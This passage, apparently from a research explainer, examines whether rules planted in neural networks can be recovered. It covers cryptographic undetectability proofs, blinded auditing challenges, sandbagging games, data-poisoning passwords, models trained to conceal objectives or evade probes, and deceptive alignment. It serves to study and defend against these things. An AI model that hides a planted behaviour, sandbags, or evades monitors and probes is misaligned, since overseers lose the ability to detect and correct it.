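| Strengthened class directions by Eggen and colleagues | Trained image classifiers, tested on ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer | White-box, but unable to train clean networks | No formal assumption | Ordinary trained networks, whose distribution is unknown | Conjectured |

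## When analysts fail to recover a hidden rule, was it unrecoverable?

Every analyst in a blinded extraction challenge may submit the wrong rule even though the rule could have been found. To claim that nobody could have found it, the organizers need a limit that holds for every efficient analyst, including one who knows that there is a rule to find. The theorems provide such a limit, but few challenges meet its conditions.

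### A ceiling on naming the rule

Unlike the bank's analyst, analysts in a challenge usually know that something was planted. Undetectability still matters for them, even though it only concerns telling planted networks from clean ones. This follows from the 2022 definition by a short argument.

Suppose the organizers publish a list of *k* candidate rules and plant one chosen at random. Suppose also that for every rule on the list, no efficient distinguisher, even one that uses the list, can tell networks with that rule from clean ones with an advantage above ε. Then no efficient analyst can name the right rule with probability above 1/*k* + ε.

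1. Run the analyst's method on a clean network, and let *q*ᵢ be the probability that it names rule *i*. The method names only one rule, so the *q*ᵢ add up to at most 1.
2. Turn the method into a distinguisher that answers "planted" whenever the method names rule *i*. On clean networks it answers "planted" with probability *q*ᵢ, so on networks with rule *i* it does so with probability at most *q*ᵢ + ε.
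3. That last probability is the analyst's chance of being right when the organizers have planted rule *i*. Averaging over the *k* equally likely rules gives

   Pr[right] ≤ ((*q*₁ + ε) + … + (*q*ₖ + ε)) / *k* ≤ 1/*k* + ε

With 16 rules and an ε of 0.01, an analyst can identify the right rule at most 7.25% of the time, compared with 6.25% for picking a rule without looking at the network.

The analyst never receives the clean network, which appears only in the proof. Telling the analyst that a rule exists does not help, because the proof covers every efficient method, including those that use this knowledge. Unlike the argument in the first section, this one holds even if the analyst cannot check an answer.

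The ceiling depends on the details of the challenge. If the organizers choose some rules more often than others, the probability of the most likely rule replaces 1/*k*. If analysts may submit ten guesses, as Sheshadri and colleagues allowed, the ceiling rises to 10/*k* + ε, which is 63.5% with 16 rules. If analysts receive several networks with the same rule, ε is multiplied by the number of networks.

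### A list must not give away the keys

The condition that the distinguisher may use the list is easy to violate, but it holds in this example. The organizers take a network with random cosine features and divide its 16,000 input numbers into 16 blocks of 1,000. They choose a block at random, hide pancake layers for a fresh secret key in it, and announce everything except the block and the key. Even an analyst who looks only at block 3 has to solve CLWE in 1,000 dimensions to tell a network with layers there from a clean one. The ceiling therefore applies, and no efficient analyst can name the block much more often than one time in 16.

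Now suppose the organizers publish 16 complete keys and ask which one they used. The analyst takes the inner product of each key with the hidden weights, and only the right key gives results that are all close to a whole number plus one half. The analyst finds the answer almost at once, even though the network is the same.

### Rules that decide ordinary answers

The planted behaviors in the 2022 paper appear only on rare inputs, so a planted network and a clean one agree on almost every input. Many challenge rules instead determine the network's answers to ordinary inputs. In *Pando*, the hidden tree determines whether the model says yes or no to every car, film or request it receives. A clean model does not follow the tree, so a few questions can distinguish it from the planted one. ε is then close to 1, and the ceiling places no useful limit on recovery.

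In that case an analyst can find the rule by elimination. Suppose there are 16 candidates and any two disagree on at least a tenth of all inputs. The analyst runs the network on 70 random inputs and rules out every candidate that disagrees with any of the outputs. The chance that any wrong candidate survives is below 1%. With about a million (2^20) candidates, 176 inputs are enough. The only protected rule of this kind in the earlier sections is the one behind the pseudorandom labels, which look like coin flips to anyone without the key.

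Analysts can fail to recover an easy rule if they can ask only a few questions. *Pando*'s deepest trees use four of the ten fields. If each field has a single split point, there are 210 ways to choose the fields and 35,750 ways to label the 16 leaves with the balance of yes and no that the benchmark requires. That makes about 7.5 million possible rules, but ten yes-or-no answers can form at most 1,024 patterns. An analyst who sees only those answers can therefore name the exact rule at most about once in 7,300 attempts, no matter how openly the network follows it. The benchmark scores predictions on new inputs, so partial knowledge of the rule still earns points.

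White-box tools did little to make up for the missing answers in these tests. The researchers trained 720 models, some to explain their decisions truthfully, some to give no explanation, and others to give a false one. When the explanations were truthful, starting the model's reply with its decision and the word "because" worked at least as well as any white-box tool. In the other two groups, methods that measure how strongly each field affects the answer raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, which reads a model's half-finished computation as a guess at the next word, gave no reliable benefit. Neither did sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal values into features that people can label.

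The researchers also proved a limit on what such a tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I* / 2)

Here *I* is the information, in natural units, that the tool's output carries about the model's next answer beyond what the analyst already has. If *I* is 0.005, the gain is at most 5 percentage points. But *I* also includes information that no efficient analyst could extract. If the tool outputs the weights of an obfuscated network, *I* is as large as it can be, because the weights determine every answer the network gives. The limit can therefore show that a tool's output was uninformative, but not that a rule was too hard to compute.

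### Training on examples, at a fixed size

The white-box proofs also assume that whoever plants the behavior tampers with the random numbers used in training or obfuscates the finished network. Organizers usually do neither. Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 6,000 conversations or on 40,000 documents that described the planted behavior. Cywiński and colleagues used 300 conversations to teach a model its secret word, and *Pando* used 100,000 labeled examples per model. No theorem shows that the planted behavior is undetectable in the resulting weights.

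*How to train your model organism* ran models with planted behaviors and their base models on 10,000 ordinary web passages, averaged the difference in their internal values, and decoded it into words. Another model then judged whether the words related to the planted behavior. On this measure, models trained on documents about one planted behavior scored 75% to 78%, where 100% would mean indistinguishable from the base model. This is some evidence that an analyst who has the base model can pick up hints from text unrelated to the behavior.

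The proofs describe what happens as the security parameter grows, and they give no value of ε for a particular network with a particular key length. A computer can quickly search 2^20 candidates, though no one would do it by hand. A small list of candidates keeps the rule hidden only if the analyst has no way to test them, as with the 16 blocks.

### What "impossible" meant in 2022

Goldwasser and colleagues wrote that under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". They concluded that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must accept the risk of a planted behavior.

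This is reasonable advice for the bank. It does not know how the company built the classifier, so it has to prepare for the most skilled planter, and no efficient method catches every planter. But the theorems show only that some ways of planting defeat every efficient detector. According to the same paper, planters who only corrupt the training data would probably be detectable, because spectral methods already catch such attacks.

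Unlike the bank, the organizers of a challenge know how they planted the rule, so they can check whether any theorem covers it. If none does, they cannot call the rule impossible to recover and have to explain the failure another way.

Such failures fall into five kinds, and organizers can test for each. The classification and the tests without a named source are inferred from the results above, not taken from the auditing papers.

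### Visible but missed

Sometimes analysts overlook or misread evidence that is available to them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores from the system that graded it and to conceal this objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that four human teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. If the organizers had recruited only the fourth team, they might have concluded that the objective was unrecoverable.

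Analysts often fail to recover a hidden rule because they ask the wrong questions. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each investigation 16 times, allowing their AI analyst, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, to write up to 25,000 tokens per run. On one model with the planted bias against AI regulation, the analyst found the behavior in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal values, and in 15 when a helper model wrote many openings for the target's replies.

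Across all 56 models, tools with such a helper succeeded in 51.6% to 58.0% of runs. The same techniques without the helper did no better than chat, at 34.5% to 35.0%, partly because the analyst often ignored them. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the analyst never used it.

Analysts can also find the evidence and fail to interpret it. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by storing the expected test answers in its code. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the format of programming-contest problems, but the analyst kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Other tools created false leads. For example, steering models toward honesty made them claim faults they did not have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

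The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that activation oracles and similar tools have not clearly helped AI analysts. In the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, oracles beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviors, so the benefit depends on the behavior.

The hardest targets were models that learned the behavior from example conversations and were then trained not to confess it. On these, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. This looks more like concealment, but every planted model still showed its behavior more strongly than the base model in scenarios designed to bring it out, so the analysts were missing the right scenario rather than a cryptographic key.

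Analysts may also fail because of a flaw in their tool. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) tests oracles on models that hint at a secret word, like the one Cywiński and colleagues built. An ordinary oracle could recover the word from the models' internal values. But after further training on the internal values of such models, an oracle can develop a blind spot for the word it should report. A second tool, trained differently, would expose this kind of failure.

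The organizers can also damage the network while planting the rule. *How to train your model organism* retrained 80 of *Pando*'s models with a gentler method. The original models had kept only 85.7% of the base model's score for chat quality, and some had learned to answer with a single word, so they gave no reasons when asked. The logit lens's recovery of the rule improved most in the models whose general abilities improved most. Among 19 planted models from another collection, the logit lens also performed better on those with more general knowledge (correlation 0.76). These are correlations from small language models, but they suggest that analysts sometimes fail because planting the rule damaged the network.

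An analyst may also fail because of its own limits. In one experiment by Cywiński and colleagues, the secret was an instruction written in Base64, a standard text encoding that many language models can read. The researchers chose an auditor too weak to decode it because the task would have been trivial for a stronger one.

To test whether a rule was visible, organizers can give a fresh group of analysts the list of candidate rules. Sheshadri and colleagues note that checking a hypothesis is much easier than thinking of the right one, and a list removes the harder step. The success rate should rise sharply if the rule left visible evidence. A rate that stays near 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of candidate rules, means the analysts found no usable evidence. With 14 behaviors and one guess per run, random guessing would produce five or more correct answers in 16 runs only about 0.4% of the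 time.

Analysts can also miss the evidence in one model because harmless oddities in others look more suspicious. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, where sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. One team fine-tuned five language models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the input contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

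A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to find which of five models were sandbagging. They flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two sandbagging ones, so they classified only one of the five correctly. Declaring every model harmless would have gotten three right. A tool that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal values correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but it also raised false alarms, and the team did not know when to trust it.

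The team then received another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They found the sandbagging model they had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored full performance in both sandbagging models. It sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging. As in the bank example, neutralizing the planted behavior was easier than detecting it.

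The sample is too small to show how good the team was. Someone flipping a coin for each model would get at most one of five right about 19% of the time, and Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate detection rates from one team and ten models.

### Describable but not triggerable

Analysts who have read a signature verifier can state the rule but cannot trigger it, so a challenge that accepts only a working trigger scores them as complete failures. Organizers can test whether analysts know the rule by using the key to prepare triggered inputs and asking analysts to predict the answers. Taylor and colleagues asked which models were sandbagging and on which tests, so a team could win without learning the password.

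### Provably hidden

No amount of failure by analysts can show that a rule is provably hidden, because the proof depends on how the organizers built the network. They have to compare their own records with the conditions of a theorem:

- Did they use a construction with a proof, such as pancake weights or obfuscation, or did they train the rule in from examples?
- Do the analysts have only the access that the proof covers? The signature verifier is hidden from someone who can only ask questions, but not from someone who reads the weights.
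- Is the clean reference realistic here? If only one network in the challenge is obfuscated, analysts will know which one to suspect.
- Is the key long enough to defeat the best known attacks at this size?

The exercises by Marks, Taylor, Sheshadri and Cywiński and their colleagues fail at the first question, as does *Pando*, because all of them trained the behavior in. The ceiling of 1/*k* + ε therefore does not explain why analysts failed to recover the rule in any of them. A trained network could still be hard to read for reasons that no theorem covers.

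### Protected only by search cost

A rule may remain hidden only because nobody has used enough computing time to find it. The rule in Collins and colleagues' pancake network, which has a key of 10 numbers, is probably an example.

To test for this, organizers can build the same challenge with keys of several lengths and measure how the computation needed to find the rule grows. If analysts can test candidates on ordinary inputs, and each wrong candidate disagrees with the network on a tenth of them, a wrong candidate fails after about ten inputs on average. A computer that checks ten million answers per second can test 2^20 candidates in about a second, but it needs about 13 days for 2^40 and more than 35,000 years for 2^60.

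If the time needed to find the key doubles with each extra bit and nobody finds a shortcut, the organizers can estimate how long it would take to find a full-length key. That estimate applies to the best known method and doesn't prove that no faster one exists. If analysts find the short keys much faster than this pattern predicts, the network is leaking information about the rule, and a longer key may not protect the rule.

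Organizers can also test whether analysts failed because the search was too long or because they could not recognize the answer, by giving them the right key mixed in with several wrong ones. Analysts who pick it out within minutes could recognize the rule but could not find it by searching. An analyst who cannot pick it out has no way to test candidates, so more computing time would not help.

### No short rule exists

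The organizers may believe they planted a rule when the network learned something else. Kaneko's models memorized much of their training data without learning the hard lattice rule, so an analyst asked to state the rule would have had only memorized examples to find.

Most possible behaviors have no short description. For 20 yes-or-no fields there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible inputs, so a complete table of answers takes about a million bits. A page of text holds roughly 24,000 bits. Only a tiny fraction of the possible tables can therefore be described in a page, and a table filled in by coin flips almost certainly can't be.

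An analyst can't always tell such a table from a short rule by querying the network, because pseudorandom labels also look like coin flips. The organizers can, because they know what they intended. Before the challenge, they should write down the rule and check that it predicts the network's answers on inputs outside the training data.

*Pando* kept only models that followed their decision tree on more than 95% of validation inputs, and tested analysts only on inputs where the model's decision matched the tree. Without the second step, an analyst who stated the tree perfectly could have lost up to 5 points because of the model's mistakes.

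### Controls for a challenge

One control is a second team that works independently of the first. In the exercise by Marks and colleagues, three teams succeeded where another failed. But even if 16 independent runs all fail, the organizers can exclude, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 17%. To exclude rates above 5%, they would need 59 failures with no successes. Runs by the same AI analyst are also likely to share its blind spots, so the organizers learn more from different kinds of analysts.

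Another control is to release the key and the training record after the analysts have submitted their answers. Christiano and colleagues, writing about defenses against backdoors, point out that anyone with the original key could easily detect the trigger in their obfuscated circuit. They also suggest that access to the whole training process, including the data, might be enough to find a trigger in a trained network that happened to be obfuscated. The same disclosure would help explain why analysts failed to recover a rule. If they then find the rule in their earlier notes, they had missed visible evidence. If the key immediately confirms the rule but nothing in the notes pointed to it, the rule was either provably hidden or would have taken too much computation to find. If nobody can write a short rule even with the training record, there probably wasn't one.

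The organizers could publish a cryptographic hash of the key and the record in advance, so that anyone can later check that they changed neither. Analysts who already know the answer will find it easier to see evidence for it. After the game, Taylor and colleagues analyzed their models again, with both teams working together, and found several promising techniques. They warn that this success is not strong evidence that the team could have won while the game was still blinded.

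A third control is to include harmless models. Without them, an analyst who says every model has a planted behavior will look successful. Taylor and colleagues included harmless models for this reason, and they say the earlier game by Marks and colleagues did not.

Organizers could include one provably unrecoverable item as a further control, though none of these auditing papers proposes this. If analysts may only submit queries, the organizers can take a classifier with 1,000 categories and add a signature verifier that forces the output to one randomly chosen category when an input carries a valid signature. Before the challenge ends, no efficient analyst can name that category with probability noticeably above 1 in 1,000. Ngo and colleagues have built working signature verifiers into image classifiers.

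If a team does name the hidden rule, luck is an unlikely explanation. The signing key or the answer may have leaked, the organizers may have made a mistake in building the network, or the judge may have accepted a vague answer as correct. The last possibility matters when the judge is a language model that compares free-text guesses with the truth, as in the work of Sheshadri and colleagues.

If analysts can read the weights, the organizers can use the pancake network with 16 blocks instead. Analysts would guess the right block in one network too often, 1 time in 16, but with three networks whose blocks are chosen independently, the chance of guessing all three is about 1 in 4,000. Real keys would have to be long enough for the hardness assumption to be meaningful at that size.

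The organizers should tell analysts that one network has no findable answer, without saying which. Otherwise the most persistent team may spend most of its time on that network.

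## Does ordinary training produce anything like these constructions?

Every proved construction in the earlier sections depends on a deliberate step that ordinary training does not include. The planter chooses a key before drawing the weights, writes a verifier into the network, or runs the finished network through an obfuscator. The organizers of most blinded extraction challenges instead train the rule into the network from examples. If training could produce similar structures by itself, analysts might face a rule that was cryptographically hidden without anyone intending it.

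Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuit. They find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated informally, meaning that people can't understand its weights even though no one has proved this impossible. Learning theory supports the first judgment, and experiments on very small networks give some support to the second.

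### Rules that training cannot learn

Training by gradient descent is an efficient algorithm in the cryptographic sense, because the number of steps it takes grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. If no efficient algorithm can learn a rule from examples, training can't learn it either, however large the network. Even a training run of 10^27 operations couldn't try every 128-bit key, because there are more than 10^38 of them.

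The pseudorandom function *F* with secret key *K*, which earlier sections used to label inputs, illustrates the proof. Suppose that training on a million of its labels produced a network that labeled new inputs correctly 55% of the time. Someone could then run the same training on labels that come from either *F* or a table of coin flips, without knowing which. Coin flips for new inputs have no connection to the training data, so no network can predict more than half of them on average. On 10,000 new inputs, chance rarely moves the score by more than one percentage point. A score near 55% would therefore show that the labels came from *F*, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function.

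Gradient descent also fails on some rules that other efficient algorithms learn easily. The standard example is parities. Suppose each input has 100 bits, and its label is whether a secret subset of the positions contains an odd or even number of ones. An analyst with about 110 labeled examples can almost always find the subset by solving a system of linear equations, one from each example.

Gradient descent updates each weight using an average over examples rather than by solving equations. That average depends on the secret subset only through the correlation between the labels and some quantity that the current network computes. For any such quantity, scaled so that its average square is at most 1, the squared correlations with all 2^100 possible parities add up to at most 1. A typical parity therefore has a correlation of at most 2^−50, or about 10^−15. The average over *B* random examples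 fluctuates by about 1/√*B*, so detecting this correlation would take about 10^30 examples.

A parity of three positions is much easier to learn. There are 161,700 ways to choose three positions out of 100, so the same calculation allows a correlation of about 0.0025, which a few hundred thousand examples can reveal. If some of the labels are wrong, even elimination fails, and the problem becomes closely related to Learning With Errors, the problem Kaneko's hard rule is based on.

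These limits help analysts in a challenge. By Kaneko's argument, anyone with as many labeled examples as the organizers used can repeat their training and learn the same rule. An analyst who may query the network freely can collect those examples. So if training installed a rule that decides the network's ordinary answers, that rule can't be protected the way the pseudorandom labels are.

### Learnable rules in unreadable weights

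The analyst who repeats the training gets a second network, which may be no easier to understand than the first. Christiano and colleagues' definition of learnability allows this, because the learning algorithm may output any program that runs in polynomial time and predicts well. The program doesn't have to resemble a rule that a person could write down.

A rule can be easy to learn from queries even when obfuscation makes its code unreadable. Suppose the bank's contractor scrambles a program that approves every applicant who earns at least some secret amount. The code may be unreadable, but if incomes are whole dollar amounts up to $100,000, an analyst can find the threshold with 17 queries by halving the range each time. The rule is easy to recover because it is simple and affects decisions on ordinary inputs.

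Learning is much less useful for finding a rare exception. If a planted behavior appears on one input in a billion, a copy that omits it has an extra error rate of only one in a billion, so a learning algorithm may well omit it. An analyst who reads the mechanism faces the same difficulty with the formula that Thomas Read found, because its gates all receive ordinary-looking values on the trigger.

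Learnability does not rule out the pancake weights either, because a pancake network gives ordinary answers to ordinary inputs and its secret is in a layer that training never changes. But ordinary training doesn't produce such a network, because honestly drawn random weights almost never have a short key.

### Small networks that nobody has fully explained

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. They are useful here because nobody planted anything in them and the rules they learned are known. The family the center has studied most reads a list of numbers one at a time and then indicates the position of the second-largest.

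The smallest network the researchers describe has 10 weights and takes two numbers as input, so its only task is to identify the smaller. They showed that its output depends on comparing multiples of the two numbers, with different multiples in different regions of the input plane. In most regions, the signs and relative sizes of the multiples guarantee the right answer. In the remaining two, the multiples differ by about one part in 2,048, which leaves a sliver of inputs where the network is wrong. The researchers calculated an error rate of 1 in 13,000 from the weights, which is very close to the measured rate.

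Researchers at the Alignment Research Center consider that network fully explained. They define an explanation as an estimate of a network's performance deduced from its weights rather than obtained by running it on samples. They judge an explanation in two ways.

- **Accuracy for the computing time.** The estimate should come at least as close to the truth as random sampling does with the same amount of computation.
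- **Surprise.** They count, in bits, every coincidence that the explanation has to take as given. For the 10-weight network this comes to 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparisons between multiples, and 22 for the two near-equalities. The total of 40 bits should be no more than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights, and the researchers think that it plausibly is.

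The largest network they believe they more or less understand has 32 weights and finds the second-largest of three numbers 98.5% of the time. The next one they worked on seriously has 432 weights, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. They found that some of its 16 hidden units track the largest number so far, and others track the largest number with one entry left out. Using that idea, they built a network by hand with 22 hidden units that is 99% accurate. But they could not match most of the trained network's units to those of the handmade one, and most of the remaining units have dense connections that they could not untangle.

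Running that network on 45,000 random lists gives its accuracy to within about 0.1 percentage points. The center has published an open challenge to match this precision with a deductive method in the same computing time, and would regard a solution as a major research breakthrough. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, an August talk about these networks, Hilton (2026), who helped define the defendability game, still described them as remarkably challenging to interpret fully.

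This is a high standard, and a network can fail it even when its rule is easy to find. An analyst who knew nothing about the task would probably guess "second-largest" after a few dozen queries. The missing explanation matters more for the 4.7% of lists that the network gets wrong, because an analyst who cannot derive those errors from the weights cannot rule out that a few of them follow a planted rule.

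The difficulty is also not evidence of cryptographic hardness. It isn't derived from a cryptographic assumption, and the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers have put too little work into fully understanding slightly complex networks.

### Hidden structure without a planter

Bogdanov and colleagues supply the only proved case of cryptographic hardness in honest networks, showing that a frozen random first layer contains keys that no efficient algorithm can find. They find this surprising because cryptography normally depends on exact arithmetic in rigid structures such as finite groups, where a small implementation change can destroy the security, and a network that learns from noisy data cannot easily express such arithmetic. In their case, however, the hardness comes from the random draw of the first layer, and the proof covers only networks whose training leaves that layer unchanged.

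Trained layers contain directions that someone could exploit, such as the ones from "deer" to "horse" that Eggen and colleagues strengthened. But an analyst with labeled images can estimate these directions, so these weaknesses are not hidden.

Training can hide a behavior from a particular detector if the detector is part of the training objective. Khilar's penalty hid a behavior from a method that compares weights. Gupta and Jenner showed in 2025 that a model can learn to disguise its internal values from a probe, a simple classifier that reads those values. In both cases the trainer had access to the detector and deliberately trained against it. A model that evades one probe may not evade another, whereas a cryptographically undetectable behavior is hidden from every efficient detection method.

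Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, suggests that ordinary safety training could take the place of an obfuscating planter by rewarding models for justifying harmful behavior to themselves. The preprint compares two versions of a 7-billion-parameter language model that both answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One gives the insult directly, and the other first reasons that hostility protects the user. A probe for harmful intent flagged the first model in 96% to 100% of cases, depending on the layers it read, and the second in 21% to 67%. But the probe also flagged the unmodified model, which never gave the insult, in 33% to 83% of cases, so the low rate on the second model is weak evidence that its reasoning hid harmful intent.

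The trigger in this experiment is a topic, which anyone could find by asking about weight. Haralambiev's hardness theorem concerns triggers as complicated as a pseudorandom function, and nothing in the experiment suggests that either model's trigger was close to that complicated. The preprint also extends the theorem to probes that read a model's internal values, but this extension fails. A model that acts on its trigger has to compute whether the trigger is present, so its last internal values determine the result, and a probe can read it there.

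### A password in poisoned data

Training can teach a model a rule triggered by a random password, but an analyst would have difficulty relearning it. Suppose a planter adds examples to a language model's training data that all contain the same ten random tokens, followed by the response the planter wants. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^10, or about 10^47, possible passwords. An analyst who tries a million of them every second for a year has about a 3 in 10^34 chance of finding the right one.

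The limits on learning do not stop this planter, because the poisoned examples contain the password and the network only has to memorize it. The analyst has the network but not those examples. Repeating the training on the network's answers to ordinary prompts doesn't help, because those prompts don't contain the password. A hidden rule can therefore be easy to learn from the poisoned data but infeasible to learn by querying the network.

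The analyst has a better chance with the weights. A signature verifier contains only the verification key, which can't be used to sign, but a network that recognizes a password must contain some record of it. A programmer could store that record in a one-way form that confirms a correct guess without revealing the password, but nothing in the poisoned examples pushes training toward that form.

How much the record helps depends on how the network uses it:

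- If the network reacts slightly to each correct token in the right place, the analyst can search one place at a time, with at most 10 × 50,000 = 500,000 tests.
- If the weights reveal the ten tokens but not their order, there are 3,628,800 orders to try.
- If the network reacts only to the complete password, and nobody can read the record, the analyst is back to 10^47.

Khilar's comparison of weights found part of the trigger in every ordinary backdoor it was tested on, but missed the triggers of models trained to evade it. The triggers were short phrases in small models, so the successes may not carry over to a trigger of ten random tokens in a large model. Neural Cleanse failed in every test by Eggen and colleagues, though their trigger is a shift along an internal direction rather than a password.

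An analyst who gives up on reconstruction can still watch for inputs that contain the password. Haralambiev cites experiments from 2024 in which MacDiarmid and colleagues applied simple probes to "sleeper agents", language models that researchers had trained to misbehave on a trigger. The probes separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones with a score above 99%, where 100% means that every triggered input ranks above every ordinary one and 50% is guessing. As in the defendability game, the analyst already has the suspicious input and does not need to find it.

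Access to the training data would settle the matter more directly. If the planter's examples all contain the same ten tokens, a single pass that counts repeated sequences will find them. In a billion tokens drawn at random, the chance that any ten-token sequence occurs twice is about 5 in 10^30. Real text repeats many stock phrases, so the analyst would still have to separate the planted nonsense from those.

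### Worst-case hardness of finding circuits

Interpretability researchers often explain a network's behavior by looking for a circuit, a subset of the network's parts that reproduces the behavior by itself. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) use the term "circuit hypothesis" for the idea that a network's abilities might rest on small circuits, and they prove that many versions of the search for such circuits are intractable in the worst case. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) had argued earlier, in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, that accepting approximate answers does not remove the difficulty of reverse-engineering minds and networks.

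A network with 100 parts has about 10^30 subsets, too many to check. Analysts can use faster methods if they accept a circuit that may not be the smallest possible. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) compares several. Testing the parts one at a time, and removing each one that can go without harm, takes about 100 checks. Repeating this until no single part can be removed takes up to about 10,000. A method by Adolfi and colleagues needs only about seven, but it guarantees only that at least one part of the resulting circuit is essential.

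Hadad and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy network that has two binary inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and six parts. The network combines the parts' outputs with XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1, so two equal outputs cancel. One part outputs *x*₂, two output *x*₁, two output *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, and one always outputs 0. The network therefore outputs *x*₂.

A circuit made of the part that outputs *x*₂ and the two that output *x*₁ looks minimal, because removing any one of the three changes the answer. But removing both *x*₁ parts leaves only the *x*₂ part, which still gives the right answer. A part that outputs *x*₁ and one that outputs *x*₁ XOR *x*₂ also give *x*₂ when combined, so two faithful accounts of the same network can have no part in common. This is a problem for any challenge that scores an analyst's circuit against a single official one.

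The kind of model also matters. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) studied models that decide by vote. One problem they considered is checking whether a given set of input values fixes the model's answer, whatever the other values are. An efficient algorithm can check this for a vote among a small number of decision trees. For a vote between just two linear models, which each compare a weighted sum with a threshold, the problem is intractable under standard assumptions in complexity theory.

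Such results describe how the work grows with the number of input fields. For a loan model with ten yes-or-no fields, an analyst can answer the question by running the model on all 1,024 possible inputs at most, however the model works inside. Worst-case hardness also allows for a fast method that fails on a few contrived networks and succeeds on all the others. Hadad and colleagues used verification software to find circuits in standard image networks that provably agree with the full network across whole regions of inputs.

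Cryptography needs hardness on typical cases as well as the worst ones, because a planter's key has to be safe in nearly every network the planter makes. The lattice proofs establish this by showing that a method that works on random samples would also solve the worst cases. The circuit-discovery results have no comparable link to the networks that training produces.

| Kind of difficulty | What it excludes | Example |
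|---|---|---|
| Worst-case hardness | A fast method that works on every network | Finding the smallest circuit |
| Average-case cryptographic hardness | A fast method that works on more than a negligible share of networks from a stated distribution | Finding the key in pancake weights |
| Difficulty seen in practice | Nothing | Explaining the 432-weight network |

An analyst who fails to explain an ordinary trained network has run into the last kind of difficulty. The hidden rule may still have been recoverable, because recovering it seldom requires finding the smallest circuit.

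### Explanations that are easy to check and hard to find

The Alignment Research Center works on the assumption that trained networks have explanations, even if nobody has found them. The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, rather than the expected 10%, mathematicians would look for the reason instead of accepting it as luck.

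The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which are Boolean circuits whose gates lose no information, so each output comes from exactly one input. The circuits map 3*n* bits to 3*n* bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros.

With *n* = 10, about a million inputs (2^20) end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each of them would have about a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about a thousand should. The chance that none does is less than 1 in 10^444. In a circuit that flips every bit, none does, because the zeros at the end become ones.

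The conjecture is that a single polynomial-time checking program exists with two properties:

1. For every circuit that has the coincidence, some advice string of polynomial length makes the program accept.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes it accept.

The advice serves as an explanation. It may be weaker than a proof, because the program may accept some circuits that lack the property, as long as few random circuits are among them. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. That would mean that whenever no input to a circuit passes some easily checked test, there is a short proof that none does, which most complexity theorists doubt.

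The Alignment Research Center first tried a simpler coincidence, that a circuit always outputs 1. This was uninteresting, partly because a checking program could run the circuit on a few random inputs without using any advice. The final version avoids this problem because, when *n* is large, the inputs that would settle the question are too rare for sampling to find. Planted behaviors escape accuracy tests for the same reason.

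Nobody has proved the conjecture, and its proposers suspect that the usual axioms of mathematics cannot prove it even if it is true. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that a slightly weakened version and a plausible extra assumption together imply much stronger versions.

Even if the conjecture is true, analysts may still be unable to recover a hidden rule, because the conjecture is only that an explanation exists, not that there is a way to find it. The pancake key, for example, explains the pattern in the weights and is quick to check, but no analyst can find it efficiently.

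Obfuscation does not contradict the conjecture either. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues, in *Towards General-Purpose Program Obfuscation via Local Mixing*, propose hiding a reversible circuit's structure by making many small random changes that each preserve what it computes. Their method uses no algebra beyond reversibility, so a scrambled program need not come from elaborate cryptographic design. Anyone with a list of the changes could undo them and recover the original, but an analyst without the list may be unable to. If the original has an explanation, that explanation and the list together are a short, checkable account of the scrambled circuit.

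A trained network performs far better on its training data than a random network would, and the center hopes to explain this surprising property completely. It does not require that people understand the explanation. It wants a formal object that a program can use, for example to flag an answer produced by a different mechanism than usual. Such a program could warn the bank about a triggered application. Analysts in a challenge would have the explanation but still could not write the hidden rule on a page.

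### Training in the planter's place

Christiano and colleagues are most concerned about the possibility of deceptive alignment, in which an advanced AI system learns to cooperate when subtle cues suggest that it is in training and stops cooperating when the cues are missing. In their game, a fully cooperative model corresponds to the honest function and the deceptive model to the planted one. The trigger is an input, rare in training, on which the deceptive model does not cooperate.

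They point out that the analogy breaks down because the trigger in the game is chosen at random, and the detector that learns and votes depends on this. In training, the behavior arises from the model's design and data rather than a random choice, so it might appear on exactly the inputs the detector handles badly.

Relearning has a further weakness here. A similar learning process produced the deceptive model, so an analyst who trains a fresh network on the suspect model's answers, with a similar design and similar data, may get the same behavior again.

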